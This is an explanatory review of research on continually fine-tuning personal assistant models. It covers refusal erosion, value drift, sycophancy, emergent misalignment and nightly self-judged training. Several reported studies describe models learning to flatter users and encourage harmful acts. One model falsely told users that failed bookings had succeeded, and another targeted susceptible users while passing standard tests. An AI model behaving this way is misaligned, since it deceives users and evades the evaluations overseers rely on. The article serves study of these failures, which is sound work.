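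They also found that some of the apparent harm was a scoring error. Models trained on multiple choice sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these answers unsafe. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by putting incoherent replies in a separate category. The two studies mostly agree that training on narrow question-and-answer tasks needn't weaken refusals. The recovery in later passes over the same data is less reassuring for Ines, because a nightly program moves on to new chats each day and probably stays closer to the early stage of training.

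### Refusals after several updates

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders, using merged adapters, one for each task. They note that Fraser and colleagues had already used one of the models, Mistral-7B, to replicate the finding by Qi and colleagues. The other model, Llama-3-8B, complied with 5.8% of harmful requests before this training.

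| Order of tasks | After first | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

The science questions raised compliance by less than 5 points when they came first, but final compliance was highest in the two orders that ended with them. The effect of one night's data may therefore depend on what the model learned on earlier nights, and a provider that tests each kind of data on a fresh copy of the base model could miss this.

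Harmful compliance averages 23% across the six task orders after the first task, 30% after the second and 34% after the third, so the increases get smaller. Mistral's rate started at 52% and went to 64%, 71% and 69%. Refusals don't seem to decline by a fixed amount with each update, but three updates are too few to tell where the decline would stop. Refusals can also decline without varied tasks, since training on three batches of code alone raised harmful compliance by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

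The usual forgetting score would not have shown any of this. On average, the models lost at most 2.3 points on the tasks they had learned earlier in the sequence.

Some of the change was welcome. Before training, Llama refused 72% of a set of harmless questions that merely look dangerous, and afterwards it refused 12%. Ines would be glad if an assistant stopped refusing to describe a museum's antique pistols. A provider needs both kinds of test, because a count of refusals alone doesn't show whether the model has become less cautious or more sensible.

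Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After ordinary training, Mistral's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the original. When they mixed example refusals into the training, the similarity was 0.72. But the model trained without the refusals complied with 70% of harmful requests, while the model trained with them complied with 1%. As with the drift measures discussed earlier, the size of the internal change didn't show whether the model had become more or less safe.

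*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports an even larger loss in a second sequential experiment, which trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from refusals. The starting score is also hard to believe, because even with perfect marks on the other two parts, the model would have needed 74% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which models of that generation usually did much worse.

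### Values

Chat data can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) wrote 550 questions on eleven contested topics, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. They sampled five answers to each question and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Bhatia and colleagues trained models on either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. With WildChat, Llama-3-3B's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral stance but raised the probability of support by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration. The researchers think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies and tended to avoid taking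 sides. If another model writes the practice conversations for Ines's assistant, the assistant could also pick up any opinions in them.

A second stage of training, on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, usually changed the model's stances much less. The two replies in a pair mostly expressed the same values, so the pairs taught the model little about values. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, this stage did change the model's stances substantially. Ines's ratings might do the same if she consistently preferred one side of an argument.

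These models started as base models, and training changed all their weights, so the experiment shows how quickly a model acquires opinions from chat data. It is weaker evidence about how easily a LoRA adapter changes the opinions of a model already trained as an assistant.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour it was not meant to change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this by fine-tuning five models on real conversations in which the replies had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when they are wrong. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the dataset had 3,667 pairs of messages, and the researchers used LoRA for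 the four open models.

Models fine-tuned to be warm made more mistakes on factual and medical questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user mentioned being sad. The models still refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their general knowledge and maths scores barely changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell, so a provider that tested only skills and refusals would have approved most of them.

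Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and concise. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in itself didn't reduce accuracy. Ines's request for plain prose without superlatives is closer to the cold style and probably won't reduce accuracy either, but her thumbs-ups for praise push the model away from that style.

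In emergent misalignment, the extreme form of this effect, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, note that harmless data can also cause it, though to a much smaller extent, and that one researcher produced it with unpopular aesthetic preferences. It can also affect real products, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case from OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model.

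### Learning from approval

A common explanation for flattery is that people reward it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three datasets of human choices between replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. Often the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

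In an important exception, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when a user made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset from recruited annotators in five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena is closer to Ines's situation because its voters rate replies in their own conversations. People seem more inclined to reward flattery when they are judging an answer about themselves or their own views.

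Retrieving user data instead of fine-tuning on it doesn't entirely avoid inappropriate agreement with the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by 7 points, without changing any weights.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of repeatedly training a model for user approval. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. The updated model then generated the replies for the next round. Ines's nightly training follows the same loop, but more slowly and with a real person.

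Within a few rounds of fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs. In another setting, it told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings when told about it. Gemma-2 models also developed harmful behaviour.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of the users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

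Williams and colleagues expect adapters for individual users to make the effect worse. They didn't test this, but it's plausible, because a model adapted to one susceptible user needn't learn to recognise that user. The simulated users, most of them played by another language model, were also much cruder than Ines, who gives a thumbs-up to a kind word about her draft. The experiments didn't measure how fast the effects of such feedback would build up over months of nightly updates.

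### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case of an update making a model sycophantic involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trained one model for everybody rather than an adapter for each user, so the case is evidence about using approval as a reward, not about LoRA.

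OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the ratings alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

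OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It couldn't expect trial users to catch the fault, because user approval had helped cause it. For the same reason, a provider that judged Ines's adapter by her ratings couldn't rely on them to reveal sycophancy.

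### Which causes a penalty could address

Penalties that keep a model close to its base work best when training overwrites an old behaviour by accident. Ines has no interest in weaker refusals, so the base model's replies to harmful requests are a good target. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that matching the base model's outputs on 500 fixed safety prompts largely prevented refusals from weakening. But the penalty also preserves the base model's faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless requests that look dangerous.

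A regularisation penalty can help keep the effects of narrow fine-tuning from spreading to unrelated behaviour, but it may also stop the model from learning the intended task. Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty on the training data reduced emergent misalignment but hindered learning on a task that required unfamiliar behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, when training updates all layers, regularisation generally can't limit the spread without also limiting what the model learns. A penalty on unrelated prompts might limit the spread with less harm to learning, since it leaves the model free to change its behaviour on the task itself.

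A penalty on L2 drift in the weights could even make it easier for a model to learn to flatter everyone than to praise only Ines's drafts. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned in one narrow domain. The penalty would have this effect if the same is true of praise.

If the reward favours agreement, a KL penalty limits how much more the model flatters the user but doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the base model flatters Ines in 10% of its replies, and flattery earns one extra unit of reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ measured from the base model, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, the share rises to 23% and stays there, however many nights the training continues. If the provider instead measures the penalty from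 the previous night's model, the odds grow by the same factor every night, and the share reaches 45% on the second night and 69% on the third. These figures assume that each night's training finds the best policy, which real training would approach more slowly. To remove the incentive, the provider has to change the reward, for example by ignoring Ines's ratings of replies that assess her own drafts.

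## Simulated users: hundreds of turns and months of nightly updates

An assistant can get worse over many updates because it may forget things it had learned correctly, or it may learn the wrong things and retain them. If a user thanks the assistant for a useless draft and the nightly program treats the thanks as approval, methods that reduce forgetting won't help, because they would preserve the wrong lesson too. Logs from real users rarely show which lessons were correct. Researchers who simulate the user know which ones were, and they can also run a year of updates in much less time.

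### Updating at every turn

*EVAF* (Haoliang Han, 2026) compared an adapter trained after every turn with one trained only rarely. (The Han of the Korean-text experiment is a different person.) The stream contained 30 facts about five invented people, mixed with 30 or 150 turns of general knowledge. The model was GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the adapters had rank 32.

The every-turn version trains the adapter for one step after each turn. The gated version scores each turn for surprise (the model's loss on it) and emotional tone, and stores the turn only if the combined score is high enough. Once it has stored four turns, it trains the adapter for five steps on those and four random earlier turns, with a penalty for moving away from the adapter's starting weights. In a stream of 600 turns, it ran this training four times.

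The table shows results from one random seed. The loss is the average per token on the 30 facts, measured at the end of the stream with only the person's name in the prompt.

| Turns | L2 figure, every turn | L2 figure, gated | Loss, every turn | Loss, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5,724 | 1,031 | 6.46 | 5.66 |
| 180 | 10,086 | 1,197 | 7.39 | 7.83 |
| 600 | about 30,000 (extrapolated) | 1,536 | 8.02 | 8.47 |

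The every-turn adapter moved much further and ended with only slightly lower losses at 180 and 600 turns. But by 600 turns there was little left to compare, because both adapters' losses were roughly what the model would have had without any LoRA training. That untrained loss averaged 8.2 on the 60-turn stream and 8.6 on the 180-turn stream.

Han estimated the figure of 30,000 for 600 turns rather than measuring it. Between 60 and 180 turns, the every-turn figure grew by a factor of 1.76, close to the square root of the threefold increase in turns. Continuing that trend gives about 18,400 at 600 turns, and reaching 30,000 would require growth almost in proportion to the number of turns. The averages over four seeds grew faster, from 5,969 to 12,996, and extending their trend gives about 30,500, which may be where the estimate comes from. Two measured lengths are too few to establish how drift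 grows.

It's also unclear what the L2 figure is. Han gives no formula but describes it as a distance from the adapter's initial weights, which suggests a distance in the factors $A$ and $B$. As explained earlier, these can change a lot without changing the model. The values are also too large for an ordinary norm. The adapter has 4.72 million weights, and each optimiser step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, 0.005. Over 60 steps, each weight can therefore move by about 0.3 and the whole adapter by about 650, far less than the reported 5,724.

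The reported distances would make sense if they were squared norms. The every-turn adapter would then have moved about 76 after 60 turns and 100 after 180, which is slower than a random walk, and the gap between the two methods at 600 turns would shrink from twentyfold to about fourfold.

Besides the adapter, Han's system trains a prefix of ten vectors that sits in front of every prompt, and it changes this prefix at every turn. By the end of the stream, the model reads a question about Alice through a different prefix from the one it had when it learned about her. Han plausibly attributes the rising losses to the prefix. On the larger model, TinyLlama, the changing prefix pushed the loss on unseen sentences to between 22 and 40, while guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens would give about 10.4. Han proposes testing each fact with the prefix that was in place when the model learned it,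 but has not yet run that test. Without it, we can't tell how much of the rise comes from forgetting in the adapter.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating less often either, because the gated version also used replay (training again on earlier examples) and a weight penalty.

Han also let the trained models write freely about each person and counted how often the text mentioned anything characteristic of the five people. After 60 turns, the rates were 81% with every-turn training, 54% with the gate and 1% without LoRA training. After 180 turns, they were 24%, 12.5% and 0.5%. Both streams contained the same 30 facts, so the extra filler seems to have weakened what the adapters had learned, although results varied widely between the four seeds. No trained adapter produced the details that distinguished one person from another, such as Alice's cello. Ines's adapter might learn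 that she writes about museums and grants without learning which deadline belongs to which council.

### True facts that fade

Studying forgetting alone requires correct training data. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) generated simulated users with histories of 700 to 1,500 days and about 600 events each, or roughly one every two days. Each event, such as a new profession, a change of project or a lunch, is true when it enters the stream. The researchers replaced the particulars with codes such as FRUIT_4 so that the model couldn't guess them from general knowledge.

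They trained a single shared adapter on Qwen3-1.7B for 15 steps after each event, and later asked it about facts that were still true. They compared this with PCGrad, which removes any part of a new gradient that points against recent ones, here the last five. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly for 15 users.

| Kind of fact | Stays true for | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA with PCGrad |
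|---|---|---|---|
| Stated once, very short-lived | 1–10 days | 76% | 91% |
| Stated once, medium-lived | 15–90 days | 26% | 64% |
| Long-lived, usually stated once | 90–3,650 days | 17% | 70% |
| Routine, stated repeatedly | 2–21 days | 72% | 96% |

Each question is asked while its fact is still true, so the model has usually had more updates since learning a long-lived fact than since learning a short-lived one. Ordinary LoRA recalled 76% of the facts it had learned within the last few days, but only about a quarter of those that stayed true for weeks or months. With an event every two days, a few dozen updates were evidently enough to make the model forget most facts that nobody repeated. This forgetting can't be explained by the model learning a wrong lesson. PCGrad's much better recall suggests that later updates were undoing earlier ones. Penalizing changes to the weights that earlier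 facts depended on hardly helped, and recall of long-lived facts was 19%.

Ines's profession is a long-lived fact, because she might mention it once and expect the assistant to know it for years. The assistant is more likely to retain her preference for plain prose, since she shows it in every correction.

A drawback of less forgetting is that an adapter also retains outdated facts, so it would keep giving Ines last year's deadline. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh asked about expired facts, the right answer was "Unknown", but none of these adapters gave it more than 1% of the time.

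Their own system therefore stores each kind of fact in two of the adapter's 32 ranks, and a small controller sets how fast each rank fades. The system scored 56% on a measure of both recall and expiry, against 42% for PCGrad and 50% for retrieval with a model of the same size. But it recalled only 34% of the long-lived facts. Several facts share each rank, and when a short-lived one arrives, the rank takes on the faster fading rate and the older fact fades too. Doubling the adapter's size to give long-lived facts their own ranks raised recall to 75%, but the model then identified expired long-lived facts as expired only 27% of the time, down from 78%.

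Training on correct facts can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the user. *User as Engram* (2026) trained a separate rank-64 adapter on facts about each of 20 simulated users. Loss on unrelated text more than tripled on average, and it rose for at least 17 of the 20. However, the paper used 1,500 training steps per fact, a hundred times as many as Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, so a nightly training program should do much less damage.

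### A year of nightly training

The closest experiment to Ines's nightly program is by Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, who ran 127 simulations of up to a year. In most of them, the model was Qwen3-0.6B and its job was to buy things in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. Each day went as follows:

1. The model attempts 30 shopping requests, and a simulated customer reacts to each attempt.
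2. A judge picks the attempts that are worth learning from.
3. At night, the program trains one rank-8 LoRA adapter for at most 40 steps on the 150 most recent examples. An attempt supplies three or four examples, one for each step.
4. In the morning, the model takes a test of 50 fixed requests, which gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well its purchases match.

Kongsilp compared several judges. The oracle uses the shop's own score and accepts any attempt that scored at least half the maximum. No real service could use this judge, but it shows what happens when the lessons are right. Another judge is the model itself, which reviews its own steps and its purchase, with or without the customer's comments. A third follows a fixed rule that counts only clear praise as success.

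The model scored about 13 before training. With the oracle, it reached 62 after one week and 63 after two. When it judged itself, it averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. When it also had the customer's comments, it fell from 45 to 23. All nine completed self-judged runs scored lower on day 14 than on day 7.

Kongsilp then extended the experiment to a year, using self-judging with the customer's comments. The five runs' average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three runs at zero. A single run with the oracle reached 64 by day 14, stayed between 55 and 64 afterwards and finished at 61.

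The oracle run is encouraging for shared adapters, because a year of nightly updates to the same rank-8 adapter didn't destroy the skill it was learning. The number of updates alone therefore can't explain why the self-judged runs failed. But the skill was very simple. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks with the oracle, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Nearly all it had learned was to finish the purchase. The model also practised this every day, and the test covered nothing else, so the run doesn't show whether a year of training damaged its algebra or its refusals.

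### Thanks for failed attempts

People are often polite about failure, and Kongsilp gave the later simulated customers this habit. When the model bought nothing, half of them gave up and left, some with warm thanks for the effort. The judge in these runs was a separate model, trained on how people react to assistants and then frozen. It was given only the request and the customer's reaction.

In three of five runs, this judge marked one to three failed attempts as successes on the first day because the customer said a polite goodbye. The program trained the model on those attempts that night, and the next morning the model scored between 0 and 3. None of the three runs recovered. When a model buys nothing, customers have no reason to praise it, but some still thank it for trying. The judge counted those thanks as success too, so the program trained on more failed attempts. Failed attempts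 made up 96–100% of the attempts used to train these three models.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the new judge misread 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of five new runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single goodbye on the first night. The improvement partly reflects hindsight, because Kongsilp designed the new judge after seeing the earlier judge fail and put an almost identical goodbye in its labelling guide.

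A careful judge doesn't help when the customers don't know that the model has failed. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. The customers sincerely thanked it for work it had done wrong, and 80% of what it learned came from failed conversations. After 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter version completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%.

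Ines can see whether a paragraph is plain, but she doesn't find out whether the budget breaks one of the council's rules until the application comes back, weeks after the program has trained on her thanks. When she writes "thanks, I'll finish it myself", she may mean that the draft was hopeless. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to win approval it didn't deserve, but the model here didn't need to learn this because the customers thanked it anyway.

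### Separating bad lessons from forgetting

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the share of failed attempts among a model's lessons had a Spearman correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Leaving out the oracle runs, which had no failed lessons and the best scores, weakens the correlation to −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular, as Kongsilp notes, because a model that has already collapsed can only produce failed attempts. Among the self-judged runs alone, where 17–47% of the lessons were failures, the share barely distinguished good runs from bad ones.

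The first night gives better evidence, since every model starts at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping runs with a separate judge, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed. These runs used at most six lessons on the first night, so one failed attempt could make up most of the training data.

Kongsilp also tried to stop the decline by protecting earlier learning. The self-judged model, with the customer's comments, got one of four designs:

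- an ordinary adapter trained throughout
- an adapter whose learning rate halves every four days
- a new rank-8 adapter every two days, with the older ones frozen
- the same, but with each new adapter smaller than the last

All four averaged between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14. If the main problem were that new updates overwrote good lessons, these changes would probably have helped more. However, they protect only weakly against overwriting. Freezing an old adapter preserves its weights, but a new adapter can still change the model's answers, as with merged adapters.

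The comparison with the oracle is also imperfect because the oracle runs had no second tries. With every other judge, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt, and if that succeeded, the program also trained the model to prefer the second try to the first. Kongsilp didn't test self-judging without second tries. The preference training used that morning's model as its reference, so its effects could build up from night to night, as in the earlier example of a penalty measured from the previous night's model.

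Bad lessons explain less of the decline in the cautious judge's four surviving runs. Their scores fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. The judge accepted so few attempts that these models learned about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 with the oracle. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause, but suggests investigating it by limiting the oracle to two lessons a day.

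One possible cause is repetition. The program trains on the 150 most recent examples, which come from about 43 lessons. At two lessons a day, each lesson stays in the training data for about three weeks, compared with about two days with the oracle. The model may have overfitted to a few old purchases, and the occasional bad lesson would also have been repeated for weeks. Runs with even fewer lessons, at most seven in two weeks, mostly kept their gains, but they stopped at day 14, before the gains faded in the cautious judge's runs. This is a reason for Ines not to train the assistant on nights when she has given it nothing new to learn.

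In the customer-service runs with the oracle, every lesson came from a task the model had completed correctly, so bad lessons can't explain the loss in performance. The model practised airline and retail tasks but never telecom. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded more often. The table gives the share of test tasks completed before training and after 30 days.

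| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |

Telecom scores fell in all six runs. The tests are small, with 20 airline tasks and 40 in each of the other areas, and Kongsilp treats changes under about ten points as noise. The airline and retail results therefore support no conclusions, but the average telecom losses are about twice that threshold. The 30-day runs had no untrained control, so each model can be compared only with its own starting score.

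Given the earlier sections, we would expect these losses in abilities that the training data don't exercise. The losses also show a problem with learning only from successes: the model is trained mostly on what it already does well. If Ines's assistant writes good introductions and poor budgets, the program will collect many more introductions than budgets to train on.

Kongsilp doesn't report how far the weights moved in any run. The collapsed adapters may have drifted further than the successful ones, or less far, because a very small change is enough to make a model stop pressing the "Buy Now" button.

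### Checkpoints and a fixed reference set

A provider that saves every night's adapter can at least find out when a problem began. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tested a way to do this in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, using three models with a billion weights or fewer each. Each model learned in turn to classify central bank statements, answer school science questions and do arithmetic, using one rank-8 adapter for all three tasks and 500 examples per task.

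After each task, the study scored the model on all three tasks and measured its KL divergence from the base model on a fixed reference set, with the updated model as $p$. The KL covers only the first token of each reply. For each checkpoint, the table gives the KL and the average accuracy on all three tasks, including those the model had not yet learned.

| Latest training task | Qwen accuracy | Qwen KL | Llama accuracy | Llama KL | Gemma accuracy | Gemma KL |
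|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0 | 42.5% | 0 | 40.4% | 0 |
| Bank statements | 52.4% | 0.47 | 53.7% | 0.49 | 52.2% | 3.02 |
| Science | 61.0% | 0.37 | 57.8% | 0.66 | 43.8% | 3.68 |
| Arithmetic | 59.1% | 3.27 | 48.5% | 3.80 | 32.0% | 8.02 |

The row for bank statements is the most useful. All three models had about the same accuracy, but Gemma's KL from its base model, measured on the reference set, was six times that of the others. When the models then learned science, Gemma lost 24 points on bank statements, while Llama lost 2 and Qwen lost none. Gemma's high KL was a warning sign that was missing from the task scores. However, this is only one model out of three, and Gemma may have a higher KL whatever it learns.

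In Qwen's last update, by contrast, average accuracy fell by only two points while KL rose almost ninefold. Paula and colleagues take changes like this as a sign that task scores can miss harmful adaptation, but they report no quality scores for the replies on the reference set and don't describe what the set contains. The arithmetic training used bare numbers as answers. A model that has learned to start its replies with a digit would have a very high KL on the first token, whether or not it had lost any knowledge.

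The arithmetic task also shows how a bad lesson can look like forgetting. Training on arithmetic made every model worse at it. Qwen fell from 49% to 38%, Llama from 44% to 24% and Gemma from 34% to 14%. This is probably because the examples gave only the final number, so the models learned to stop writing out their working. All the answers were presumably correct, but they taught a harmful way of answering. The usual forgetting score wouldn't include this loss, because it measures decline from the score after training on the task, which is already lower. A provider can catch the loss by comparing scores immediately before and after each update.

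Across 18 checkpoints from both task orders, KL had a correlation of −0.68 with average accuracy. The correlation was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 (not statistically significant) when arithmetic came first. A general reference set can also miss the loss of particular lessons. Wu found that forgetting tracked drift on each lesson's own prompts much more closely than drift on general text, so Ines's provider would need to add prompts for her plain style and her deadlines.

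Paula and colleagues propose automatically reverting to an earlier checkpoint when the KL divergence passes a threshold. The threshold would be difficult to choose, because a limit of 3 would have rejected Gemma's first update, which raised its average accuracy by 12 points, while even a limit of 4 would have accepted Llama's last update, which lowered its accuracy by 9 points.

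## Recorded user histories: when preferences really change

Real people's preferences change, so a model fine-tuned on their purchases and reviews should forget some of what it learned. If the fine-tuning method preserves everything, the model will keep recommending what they used to like. But recorded histories, unlike simulated ones, don't show which learned preferences still hold.

The amount of old history still worth keeping varies. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) put part of a user's history in the prompt of an unpersonalised model and measured the model's loss on what the user wrote later.

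| History in the prompt | Product reviews | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Same user, most recent | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| Same user, random earlier part | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| Same user, oldest | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| None | 2.523 | 2.046 |
| Another user | 2.539 | 2.058 |

For reviews, the oldest history still gave about a third of the benefit of the most recent history, but for abstracts it was slightly worse than no history.

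Kim and Kim compared the first and last fifths of each user's history and found differences 1.9 to 7.1 times as large as those between random parts of the same history. They rightly don't assume that every difference is a change of preference. Each researcher in their abstract data has more than 500 publications, so some of the change in style probably comes from changes in co-authors.

Xie and colleagues also ran a test that scores keeping and discarding preferences separately. They used film ratings to build artificial users, each of whom likes or dislikes four genres. A second batch of ratings confirms some of these preferences, reverses others and leaves the rest out. The model has to predict whether the user would like a new film, so guessing scores 50%.

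| Method | Confirmed | Reversed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| LoRA adapter retrained on both batches | 78% | 51% | 65% |
| WASP with a fixed user state | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| WASP with an updated user state | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The fixed version retains old preferences almost perfectly, so it is wrong about 99% of the reversed ones. The retrained adapter was trained on two ratings in each direction for a reversed genre, and it does no better than chance.

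WASP uses a second network, with 836 million weights, to generate each user's adapter directly from the new interactions and a stored summary of the user, instead of training the adapter. Its perfect score on reversals is less impressive because the network was trained on 96,000 episodes of the same kind. Every reversal in those episodes was also a real change of taste, so the test doesn't show whether WASP can distinguish one from a passing mood.

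### PESO: one adapter tied to its last version

Yoo and colleagues studied the problem in a recommender, a model that reads a list of a person's past purchases and generates the next one. Their method, PESO, keeps training one adapter shared by all users and penalises it for moving away from the version saved at the end of the previous period. Each user's history goes in the prompt.

The penalty works as follows:

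1. Take one factor, $A$ or $B$, of one adapted matrix, and write its entries as a list $v$. Do the same for the saved version, $v'$.
2. Apply softmax to each list, which raises $e$ to the power of every entry and divides by the total. Each list now consists of positive numbers that add up to 1.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two lists, with the new one as $p$.
4. Add up the results over all the factors, multiply by a constant $\lambda$ and add this to the ordinary training loss.

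$$L=L_{\text{next item}}+\lambda\sum_g \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(v_g),\,\mathrm{softmax}(v'_g)\big)$$

This is a penalty on weights, although it uses KL. The lists aren't probabilities of anything the model might output.

Suppose a factor has two entries, both zero. If training moves them to 0.1 and −0.1, the divergence is 0.005. If it moves both to 0.1, the divergence is zero, although the model has changed. For small changes, the divergence is approximately half the variance of the changes, with each entry weighted by its softmax value. Yoo and colleagues argue that this weighting protects the larger entries. But entries of a LoRA adapter are typically a few hundredths, and an entry of 0.05 gets only 5% more weight than an entry of zero, so the weighting can have little effect.

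In practice, the penalty is probably close to an ordinary squared distance averaged within each factor. A plain L2 penalty did about as well as no penalty in their comparison, but L2 sums the squares instead of averaging them, so at the same $\lambda$ it is 10,000 times stronger for a factor with 10,000 entries. The result therefore depends on how they tuned each penalty. They chose PESO's $\lambda$ from five values between 0.5 and 8, but they don't say how they set it for L2.

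Their theory is clearer about what such a penalty keeps. In the L2 case, with the loss approximated as a quadratic, the trained adapter ends up between its old position and the best position for the new data. Along each direction, it covers this share of the distance:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how strongly the new data respond to movement in that direction. With $\lambda=2$, the adapter moves 80% of the way where $\sigma^2$ is 8 and 20% of the way where it is 0.5. It doesn't move where the new data provide no evidence, which is sensible for a preference that didn't come up this month. But the formula accounts only for the amount of evidence, so a week of writing wedding speeches can move the adapter as much as a lasting change in preference. The saved version is also updated every period, so the penalty limits each step but not the total distance from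 the base model.

### Results on Amazon reviews

Yoo and colleagues tested PESO on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, films and books. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the earliest 60% of each dataset and split the rest into four later blocks. After each block, the model suggested ten items for every user. The table gives the share of users whose last item in that block was among the ten.

| Method | Instruments | Films and TV | Books |
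|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.16% | 2.31% | 2.83% |
| One adapter, no penalty | 2.53% | 2.47% | 5.57% |
| Cumulative adapters | 2.15% | 1.30% | 4.02% |
| Cumulative, latest only, inherited start | 2.55% | 2.37% | 5.42% |
| PESO | 2.68% | 2.51% | 5.69% |

PESO comes first every time, but the margins are tiny. The averages cover three blocks with about 5,900 test users for instruments, so PESO's lead over the unpenalised adapter is about nine people. For films it is two or three people, and for books six or seven. The tables have no error bars. PESO also came first on Yelp check-ins, and its consistency across datasets is some evidence that the penalty helps, but the benefit appears small.

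Updating at all mattered much more, at least for books, and so did the size of the updates. On instruments, training on the later blocks at the original learning rate did worse than not updating. The best learning rates were 5–10% of the original, roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Retraining on the whole history from the start reached 2.31%, below the 2.53% for an adapter trained on each block in turn. Yoo and colleagues think this is because retraining gives old and new purchases equal weight.

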